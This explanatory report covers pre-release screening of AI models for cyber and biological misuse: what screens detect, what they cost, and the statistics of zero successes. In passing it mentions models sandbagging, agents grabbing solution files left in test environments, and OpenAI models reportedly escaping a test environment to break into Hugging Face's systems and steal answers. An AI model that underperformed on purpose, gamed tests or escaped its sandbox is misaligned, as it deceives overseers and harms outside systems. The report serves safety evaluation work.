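# Pre-release tests of AI models for cyber and biological misuse: what they cost and what they can detect

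## What a first-pass screen is

A first-pass screen is a quick, mostly automated set of tests for deciding whether a new AI model needs closer study before release. The models are generative, meaning they produce text, computer code or other output in reply to a request. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The tests look for abilities that would help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. A model that shows little of either can go ahead with ordinary checks, while one that shows more goes on to an in-depth assessment, which is slower and involves experts, human trials, retraining or large amounts of computing.

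*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by the AI policy research group GovAI, lists testing as a safeguard alongside training-data filtering, further training, monitoring and access control. Testing doesn't stop attacks by itself, but it helps developers decide on what conditions to release a model and how to design the other safeguards.

### Ability, willingness and harm

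A screen measures dual-use capability, which is an ability that serves legitimate work and could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, people who repair software need to find flaws in it, and so do intruders. Knowing why a virus culture failed helps a vaccine laboratory, but it would also help someone growing a pathogen to cause harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, uses the related term "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets this definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against the dangerous use.

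That last provision separates what a model can do from what it will do when asked. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and such a reply, called a refusal, is weak evidence of what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has examined, though for some kinds of request the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, a user can remove the refusals with further training.

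*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes "dangerous capability evaluations", which include first-pass screens, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model would do harm of its own accord. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user is malicious.

Actual harm depends on more than a model's test score. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are requirements such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state programme starts with most of them and a lone novice with very few, so the same model creates different risks depending on who uses it. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, where a model with the right tools can act for itself,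 whereas a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory work that text cannot supply. At best, a screen can show which rungs a model might add.

### From question sets to human trials

Testing usually starts with question sets. A program gives the model a few hundred fixed questions, often multiple-choice, and checks the answers against a key. Next come automated agent tasks, in which the model works at a computer. This requires a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, so it can issue a command, read the result and try something else. In a typical cyber exercise, called "capture the flag", the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The string proves that the model succeeded, so nobody has to grade the attempt. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Testers cap each run with a token budget, which limits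 how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments called tokens.

A virologist or security specialist then reads what the model wrote and judges whether a malicious person could use it, or questions the model as such a person might. Human trials take even longer. One group of novices attempts a task with the model's help, and another attempts it with other resources such as the internet. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift.

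*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives rough durations. Comparing a new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing for a specific ability that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole stretch of an attack, which can include human trials, requires so many resources that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model and suggests doing it periodically. The order of these tests is loose in practice, and developers often run several kinds in parallel.

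A first-pass screen excludes any test that requires a specialist to judge individual answers, or requires the tester to recruit participants, retrain the model or commit a large computing budget. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* draws a similar line between automated "scalable evaluations" that keep pace with frequent releases and expert-led "deep dives". The boundary is less clear in cyber testing. A short agent task fits in a first pass, but a long attempt at a multi-step attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, can use too much computing even if it is just as automated.

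The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which spans nine countries and the European Union, calls automated tests particularly valuable as a "screening tool" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance also warns that the decision to automate pushes testers towards measuring what a machine can score easily, which may be only a stand-in for the ability they care about.

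### An imaginary screen

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to release its weights. The figures in this example are assumed. The company's previous model, which experts examined and judged safe to release, scored 60% on a set of 300 multiple-choice biology questions. Before testing the new model, the company writes down that a score of 65% or more will trigger an in-depth assessment.

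The new model answers 174 questions correctly, gets 81 wrong and refuses 45. Its score is 58%, which is below the trigger. But the scoring program counts refusals as wrong answers, so the company repeats the test on an in-house version with weaker refusal training. (The Frontier Model Forum lists testing such "low-refusal" versions among common good practices.) This version correctly answers 36 of the 45 questions the first one refused, and answers the rest as before. The score rises to 210 out of 300, or 70%, which crosses the trigger.

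Between the two scores, the company used a simple form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It could also have reworded the questions or let the model reason for longer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to try such changes on different questions from the ones used for the final score. It calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

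For the cyber half, the company sets ten agent tasks and allows ten runs at each, with a limit of one million tokens per run. The model solves four of the tasks at least once, the same four that its predecessor solved. The company passes only the biology result on to two virologists.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The virologists may find that the model recites textbook facts well but is useless at the practical troubleshooting a novice would need. In that case, the 70% was a false alarm. If the model is good at troubleshooting, stopping at 58% would have produced a false negative, a result that misses a dangerous ability.

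A screen can miss a dangerous capability because the model refuses, the prompts are poor, the token budget runs out too soon, or the copy of the model is faulty. The model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. An unexpectedly low score is therefore a reason to check the set-up, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. A screen can raise a false alarm because the training data contained the test questions, an agent found a solution file left in the test environment, or cheap tests are easier than real-world tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that more rigorous and realistic testing may not confirm a concern raised by a cheap benchmark.

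Moving the trigger reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The imaginary company would have let this model through with a trigger of 75%, but a trigger of 55% would have flagged even the old model that experts had judged safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may choose to send too many models on for further study, since missing a danger is worse than doing an unnecessary assessment. This seems sensible as long as the trigger still sorts models. It stops doing so at saturation, when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them or rules out risk. Every new model then trips the trigger, so the screen doesn't save any work.

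### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

Screens are better suited to ruling out a danger than to establishing one, because they use tasks that are easier than the harmful one. If a model cannot spot a security flaw in a short snippet of code, it will probably not find one in a realistic program. If it can, it may still fail on the realistic program, so it needs further testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advises starting with inexpensive tests that could indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and moving to more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Establishing a danger takes evidence from something closer to the real activity, such as working attacks on real software, or novices who complete difficult laboratory steps with the model and fail without it.

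If a developer can show that a model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, it has a simple case for release, which the UK AI Security Institute calls an inability safety case. Otherwise, the developer must show that its safeguards hold or that society can withstand the misuse.

Even a well-made argument from inability has weaknesses. Experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails their test may still help an attacker in a way nobody measured. An attacker can also pair a model that plans well with another that executes well. Tools and prompting techniques improve after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat results as valid for only a limited time. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

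Until recently, a clean result was normal. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that the company's most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's threshold for them. OpenAI did not claim in either document that Astra has these capabilities, but it wrote that this evidence, together with an intrusion by its models into another firm's systems, had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment.

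### Who screens, and the two senses of hosting

Developers screen their own models, and most frontier developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, according to the Frontier Model Forum, unless a model has a worrying specialisation, such as training mainly on biological sequences. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers behind the leaders, begins with low-cost evaluations. Under the EU's code of practice, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of models that carry systemic risk run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points and complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

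Government institutes also test models, including ones already available to the public. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for independent testers, who often have little money. The guidance leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice.

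Hosting platforms, which store models made by others and distribute them or run them for users, could in principle screen models too. But the specific steps the U.S. AI Safety Institute proposes for these platforms are terms of service and systems for monitoring and reporting misuse, and don't include testing what a model can do.

"Hosting" can mean running a model for users or distributing other people's models, and some platforms do both. An operator that runs a model keeps it on its own machines, pays for the computing behind each reply, and can watch for misuse or switch the model off. A distributor stores files for people to download. It may never run the models, and it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that once weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing a model are severely limited.

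The difference also affects a screen's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies running the same model for users may offer versions with materially different capabilities, for example because one company has stored the parameters at lower precision to save money. A tester who examines the weaker version can underestimate the capabilities available to someone with the original files.

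### Three costs

The cost of a screen can mean any of three sums. The first is the cost of building the test, which includes writing the 300 biology questions, checking the answers, setting up the practice machines and measuring how well human experts do. The test's makers pay this once and can reuse the test on many models until the questions leak into training data or the test saturates.

The cost of running the test recurs with each model and each substantially changed version. In the example, it covers 600 questions that the model answers or refuses, at most 100 million tokens of agent runs, and the hours staff spend reading transcripts for bugs and cheating.

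Acting on the result may cost far more. The imaginary company must pay its virologists and delay the release while they work. If they confirm the danger, it may have to add safeguards or give up its plan to publish the weights. Much of this expense also follows a false alarm, so a screen that is cheap to run can still be expensive overall. Serving cost, the cost of running a model for its users after training, grows with use, while the cost of running a screen does not. Any claim that screening costs some percentage of training or serving therefore depends on which of the three costs it includes.

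## What screens cost beside training and serving

Testers have published a fair number of costs for building and running tests, but almost none for acting on the results. The published costs come from different years, models and token budgets, and most testers counted only part of what they spent.

### The published prices

The clearest figures for the cost of building a test come from a METR post by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, an eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices. The trial cost $1.9 million. The post gives an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. So the human trial, which belongs to in-depth assessment, cost less than LAB-Bench, which a first-pass screen might use.

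Testers can reuse a question set on later models, but the METR author thinks this advantage is smaller than it looks, because models beat most biology benchmarks within months. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the organisers have recruited participants.

Nearly all published prices for running tests are for agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens per cyber task, to keep results comparable over time. For its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised the limit to 50 million to detect abilities that smaller budgets miss. At that limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's partner Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, let agents take up to 1,000 turns. Its average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges and up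 to $20 on most others, but approached $100 on a few hard ones.

Shorter runs are much cheaper. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) had eight models attack practice web services and used a panel of three models to judge how stealthy the attacks were. The 771 runs cost $345, or about $0.45 each, and judging made up 18% of the bill.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) come closest to giving a complete price for a first-pass cyber screen. They ran each model three times on each of Cybench's 39 capture-the-flag challenges, which come from security competitions, and capped spending at $2.10 or less per run. The whole set cost between $30 and $95 per model for models that mostly engaged with the tasks. Claude Fable 5 cost only $1.64 because it refused all 117 times, so a very low cost is a reason to check for refusals.

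The largest public record of testing costs is from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on standard tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. None of these tests is for misuse, but they are run in a similar way. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives HAL's cost as about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives $46,000, after HAL had added more runs, and a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the tests.

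| Stage | What the money bought | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Virology Capabilities Test | about $0.4 million (estimate) | METR |
| Building | LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | METR |
| Building, plus one round of running | Active Site laboratory trial | $1.9 million | METR |
| Running | AISI's cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens per run | about $10 per run on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
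| Running | Irregular's cyber challenges, up to 1,000 turns per run | under $1 to nearly $100 per run | AISI |
| Running | Cybench, 117 runs per model | $30 to $95 per model, or roughly $0.25 to $0.80 per run | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Running | StealthBench, 771 runs over eight models | $345, or $0.45 per run | Dawson and Wood |
| Running | HAL, 21,730 runs over nine models | about $40,000, or $1.84 per run | Hugging Face |

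The cost of running the same test varies widely between models because providers charge very different rates. At April 2025 prices, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench would cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Accounting errors can also distort reported costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one HAL run as $42, compared with the published $489.

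Caching explains that error. An agent sends its whole record of work back to the model at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has already processed. Providers store this text and charge about a tenth of the normal rate to read it again. A tester who overlooks the discount can overstate the bill several times over.

### A $7,800 screen

Every figure in this example is an assumption, but the first three match real figures. A company tests a new model on 78 cyber tasks, the number of UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tasks in one analysis in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. It runs the model ten times on each task, as AISI did with several models on a cyber range. Each run costs $10, AISI's average at the 50-million-token limit.

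78 tasks × 10 runs × $10 = $7,800

If the model cost $50 million to train, the screen adds about 0.016% to that cost. If the company serves the model from one machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do the computing, at $2.50 per GPU-hour, serving costs $480 a day and the screen costs as much as 16 days of it. If the company instead spent $200 fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it a little further, the screen costs 39 times as much as the fine-tuning.

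AISI's $10 average comes from models that are about a year old. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* gives Anthropic's newer rates, for July 2026. Per million tokens, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 to write text to the cache, $1 to read cached text and $50 for output. Claude Opus 5 cost half as much in every category.

Suppose that a run uses all 50 million tokens, and that 48 million of them are cached text, 1.5 million are new text going into the cache and 0.5 million are output. This split is also an assumption. The run costs:

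- on Opus 5, (48 × $0.50) + (1.5 × $6.25) + (0.5 × $25), or about $46
- on Fable 5, twice that, or about $92

The Opus figure is consistent with AISI's maximum of less than $60. If all 780 runs reached the token limit, the screen would cost about $35,800 on Opus 5 and $71,600 on Fable 5. Without the cache discount, the Fable bill would exceed $400,000. With the discount and AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, the Fable bill would be roughly $3,600, or a little more, because shorter runs re-read less text and so benefit less from the discount.

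Prices have fallen since July. In September, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Part of each saving came from greater efficiency, which may not reduce the cost of a run that uses its whole budget. So $71,600 is a reasonable high estimate for this screen.

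The actual cost of a test depends partly on how well the model does. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a network-attack challenge that a model solved in about 4% of runs. The average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15, because a model stops when it reaches the goal and otherwise continues to the limit. A model that keeps trying and fails at everything is therefore the most expensive to test. This makes budgeting awkward, because developers hope for that result.

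### The choice of denominator

The cost of screening as a percentage of training cost depends heavily on what "training" includes. People usually mean the final training run, which produces the released model. But developers also pay for smaller experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what three companies spent on their final training runs. They calculated GPU-hours by dividing the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each released model by the number a GPU performs in an hour, allowing for the large share of a chip's capacity that goes unused. They multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 and compared the result with each company's total spending on research computing. For two of the companies, the spending totals came from stock-market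 filings.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. These estimates are highly uncertain. For example, a single video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the company disclosed too little to estimate that model's cost precisely. Still, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than final runs. The same screen would therefore look four to ten times cheaper when compared with all research computing instead of final runs alone.

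The $50 million in the example is also low for a leading developer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that single training runs would approach $1 billion that year. The newest public figures, from Anthropic's stock-market filing, cover the first half of 2026, when it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use.

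H100 rental prices rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to an index cited in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Compared with | $7,800 screen | $71,600 screen |
|---|---|---|
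| $200 fine-tune (assumed) | 39 times the cost | 358 times the cost |
| Eight-GPU server at $2.50 per GPU-hour | 16 days | 149 days |
| Eight-GPU server at $4.50 per GPU-hour | 9 days | 83 days |
| $50 million training run (assumed) | 0.016% | 0.14% |
| MiniMax's final runs over a year, about $32 million | 0.024% | 0.22% |
| OpenAI's final runs in 2024, about $480 million | 0.0016% | 0.015% |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | 0.00013% | 0.0012% |
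| Anthropic's serving, first half of 2026 | 51 seconds | 8 minutes |

Higher GPU prices make the screen look cheaper relative to serving only if the screen's price stays the same. A company that runs the screen on servers it rents pays the higher rate for both, so the ratio doesn't change. A developer who spent $200 on a fine-tune wouldn't test it at Fable prices, since the model is probably small and cheap to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, cost about $0.42 per run in the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues. At that rate, 780 runs cost $326, which is 1.6 times the cost of the fine-tune. Their full set of 117 Cybench runs on the same model cost $49, about a quarter of the cost of the fine-tune.

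Testing a small fine-tune can cost more than training it. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a study of small fine-tunes on a rented training service, where the main expense was generating answers to evaluate. Each experiment involved about 600,000 generated answers and only about 270 training steps. The cost depended almost entirely on the design of the evaluation, so researchers could calculate it before training.

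The percentages in the table exclude the cost of building the tests. If 20 developers split the $2.9 million cost of LAB-Bench equally and each used it on one model, each would pay $145,000, twice the high estimate for running the cyber screen. A company that paid for LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and a laboratory trial by itself would spend $5.2 million, about a tenth of the cost of a $50 million training run. On these figures, the cost of a screen depends more on how many models the tests are used on than on the price of tokens.

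### Two opposed trends

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a short talk by Cottier (2025), describes two opposing trends in these prices. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, do better on many tasks when users spend more on running them. Finding the most a new model can do is therefore expensive, and Cottier guessed that doing this thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of reaching any given benchmark score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

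Cottier worries that an ability found only in expensive tests today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use. If nobody pays for those tests, there will be no warning before the ability becomes widely available.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) checked both trends against a larger set of prices. They estimated that the cost of running a whole benchmark fell 5- to 10-fold a year for models with the same score, much less than the top of Cottier's range. They attributed the difference to counting the extra tokens that newer models use, covering a later period and including many more models. The cost of running the best model available at any time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

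Their evidence is weakest on SWE-bench Verified, the test that matters most for cyber screens because repairing software resembles agent work more than answering exam questions does. Their central estimate for this test is a 4.7-fold fall each year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

Other signs suggest that attacks are getting cheaper, though. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models matched the cyber performance of frontier models from four months earlier at a fraction of the cost. Irregular's expected cost per success for the network-attack challenge was $965. Assuming prices for this kind of task fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the expected cost would be $97 to $193 a year later. A developer that wants its screen to stay valid for a year should therefore test with a larger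 budget than today's attackers can afford.

Thorough testing, by contrast, has been getting more expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general collection of ten tests, cost $4,970 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 on Fable 5, which replaced it at the top of the rankings. Cyber testing is getting more expensive mainly because the tasks are getting longer. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With the Opus 5 prices and token split from the earlier example, a billion tokens cost about $920. A screen with 780 runs of that length would cost about $716,000, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on serving in 78 minutes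 but more than most university groups could pay.

### Is evaluation a new compute bottleneck?

The Hugging Face article argues that the price of testing now determines who can do it. It reports that researchers could cut the computing for older, fixed-question benchmarks 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is 2- to 3.5-fold. Some newer benchmarks require the tester to train models from scratch, and no general method makes those cheaper. Running each task eight times instead of once would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The article concludes that universities, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach any technical limit, which leaves developers to check their own work.

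The same article concedes that evaluation still looks like a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Computing costs are therefore no obstacle to a misuse screen for a frontier developer, since even the $716,000 version would be a small expense.

The cost to outside testers depends on the subject. Question sets in biology are cheap to run. In April 2025, GPQA-Diamond, a set of about 200 difficult science questions, cost an estimated $81 to run on GPT-4.5 and about $1 on DeepSeek-R1. At Fable 5's output price, a set of 300 biology questions would cost $150 if the model wrote 10,000 tokens for each. The expensive parts of biology testing are writing good questions and running human trials. Even for trials, the METR author says the main barrier is finding skilled staff, especially people to run operations, rather than money.

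The argument has some force for cyber tests. HAL's $320,000 covers nine models, or about $36,000 each, which is almost exactly what the example screen costs when every run on Opus 5 goes to the limit. A government institute can pay that for each important model, and AISI doesn't expect the cost per run to become unmanageable. It attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. A small charity or academic group could afford Cybench but would struggle to pay for long tasks on every new release, and a platform with thousands of models to check would have to pay for even a $50 screen thousands of times.

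The article's most dramatic examples have little to do with misuse. One is The Well, a collection of physics and biology simulations on which a tester must train a new model design 80 times, using about 960 GPU-hours. A first-pass screen involves no training. The article also recommends cutting agent costs by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This works well for ranking models, but it removes the tasks that earlier models could not do, and a misuse screen is meant to detect the first successes on those tasks.

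So the cost of evaluation limits some people who want to screen models, but mostly not the companies that build the most capable ones. If those companies test too little, the price of tokens is not a plausible reason.

### What the bills leave out

Most published running costs are token costs. Kassianik and colleagues say their figures exclude servers, storage and analysts' time reviewing results. That time can easily cost more than the tokens. Reading all 780 transcripts from the example screen to look for bugs, refusals and cheating, at ten minutes each and $100 an hour, would take 130 hours and cost $13,000, compared with $7,800 for the runs. Preparing a new kind of test takes even longer, and the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year.

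Cost estimates often leave out failed runs as well. Dawson and Wood excluded runs that failed for technical reasons and estimated costs from the average length of the recorded runs. They first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a reseller whose content filter interfered, and in 50 of 70 runs the model never used a tool. They had to start again with special access from OpenAI. They also dropped Claude Opus 5, which refused the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took no steps in 87% of runs over two attempts. A budget based on $0.45 per run would not have covered these abandoned and repeated tests.

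The running costs in the table also leave out secure facilities. A cyber test needs an environment that the model can't escape. Dawson and Wood recount how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a benchmark and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers.

Developers publish even less about testing costs than outside testers do. Irregular notes that the reports accompanying new models usually give success rates but little or nothing about cost. Outsiders have to use list prices, which may be far from what a developer pays. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, so $7,800 of testing at list prices might cost it around $1,200 in computing. But the company says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it also loses revenue if testing uses machines that could have served them.

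Delay is probably the largest omitted cost. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion over those six months, or about $90 million a day. Assuming a new model would add 5% to revenue, holding it back for a week while experts investigate an alarming result would forgo or postpone about $31 million. That is about 4,000 times the cost of the $7,800 screen that produced the result.

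## What zero successes can prove

The $7,800 screen in the earlier example gave a model ten runs at each cyber task. A model that fails all ten might still solve the task in one run out of fifty, and whether that matters depends on how many times an attacker can try.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the model's true success rate on a task, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which n straight failures would be only 5% likely:

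(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred failures therefore rule out success rates above about 3%, in the sense that a model with a higher rate would fail a hundred times in a row less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 3% also depends on what the tester had reason to expect beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

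The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications, and recommended it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the exact solution in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten runs, this lowers the bound from 30% to 26%. They also use the formula in reverse to choose the size of a trial before it starts.

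### A task solved in 1.7% of runs

Irregular describes a challenge based on a misused cryptographic scheme, which a model solved in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run. If 1.7% is the true rate, a test of ten runs has an 84% chance (0.983¹⁰ ≈ 0.84) of producing zero successes and missing the ability.

| Runs | Cost | Chance that every run fails | Upper bound if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $19 | 92% | 45% |
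| 10 | $38 | 84% | 26% |
| 50 | $191 | 42% | 5.8% |
| 100 | $381 | 18% | 3.0% |
| 175 | $667 | 5% | 1.7% |

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs 175 runs. Real tests usually use far fewer. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, recent models averaged five runs at each of the institute's harder capture-the-flag tasks, and the leading models averaged ten on its 32-step network attack. That is enough to compare average scores across a set of tasks, but not to rule out occasional success on any one of them.

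Combining runs from different tasks limits the average success rate, but the rate on one task can be much higher. If a model failed all 780 runs of the example screen, its average success rate across the 78 tasks would be below about 0.4%. But it could still solve one task, which an attacker would choose, a quarter of the time and never solve the other 77.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to judge how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The ratio compares how probable the result is if the model is dangerous with how probable it is if the model is safe. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model solves the cryptography task in 1.7% of runs or that it never does. Ten failures with no successes lower the probability that the model can solve the task from 50% to 46%, and 100 lower it to 15%.

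Kaur also derives how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe. If the odds start out even, the model has to fail 269 times in a row to reach that threshold, and those tests cost about $1,025.

The even odds are an assumption that often leaves out things testers know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later, and that it is better to start from all the available information. For example, if a company's last model solved a task in three runs out of ten and its more capable successor fails all ten of its runs, a broken test is a more likely explanation than a lost ability.

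### Expected cost per success

A model with success rate p needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once. If each run costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. Irregular estimates this cost by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeed. Its two published examples are the cryptography challenge and the network attack from the previous section, in which the model moves between machines and exploits a publicly known flaw.

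| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success | Cost of a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $667 |
| Network attack | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $2,853 |

The last column is calculated from Irregular's figures. Its values are about three times the expected cost, because a few unlucky attackers need many more runs than average. An attacker with $224 to spend on the first challenge has a 64% chance of solving it.

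The network attack has a higher success rate, but it costs over four times as much to complete. Irregular's main point is that both sums are small. Although a 1.7% success rate sounds like failure, almost any criminal could afford $224, so Irregular would treat the challenge as practically solved.

These estimates can be very imprecise when successes are few. Irregular doesn't report how many runs it made. One success in 24 runs would give roughly the network attack's success rate, but the 95% confidence interval would be 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, that interval implies an expected cost per success between $190 and $38,000.

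### What a failed search rules out

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defined the same ratio before Irregular did, and set it to infinity for a model that cannot solve the problem. That is correct if the true success rate is zero. But zero successes in n attempts show only that the rate is probably below 3/n, which gives a lower bound on the cost.

Suppose the tester spends S in total on n runs, so that each costs S/n. Dividing that by the highest plausible success rate gives the lowest plausible expected cost per success:

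(S/n) ÷ (3/n) = S/3

The number of runs cancels out, so only total spending matters. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one the tester abandoned after $2. By this formula, the first result rules out expected costs below about $3,300, and the second rules out expected costs below 67 cents.

The example screen spends $100 on each task. If every run of a task fails, the formula rules out costs per success below about $33 (the exact version gives $39). Irregular thinks the attackers it has in mind could afford attacks costing $100 or even $1,000, and the screen can't rule out any cost in that range. Ruling out costs below $1,000 takes about $3,000 of failed runs on each task, or $234,000 for all 78.

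Choosing different tasks is usually cheaper than buying more runs. Kaur shows that a failure is stronger evidence of safety when there is a wider gap between how often a dangerous model would succeed and how often a safe one would. If a dangerous model would succeed nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. In Kaur's example, a dangerous model produces harmful output once per 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, so the same shift takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output.

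A first-pass screen uses tasks easier than the real attack because failing an easier task is stronger evidence that a model is safe. If any dangerous model would solve a task 90% of the time, two failures are enough to clear a model, since a dangerous one would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. But if the task is so easy that safe models solve it 85% of the time, most of them will be flagged as dangerous, and even a failure will be only weak evidence of safety.

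But someone has to measure that 90% by running the test on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report their scores.

### Four assumptions behind the bound

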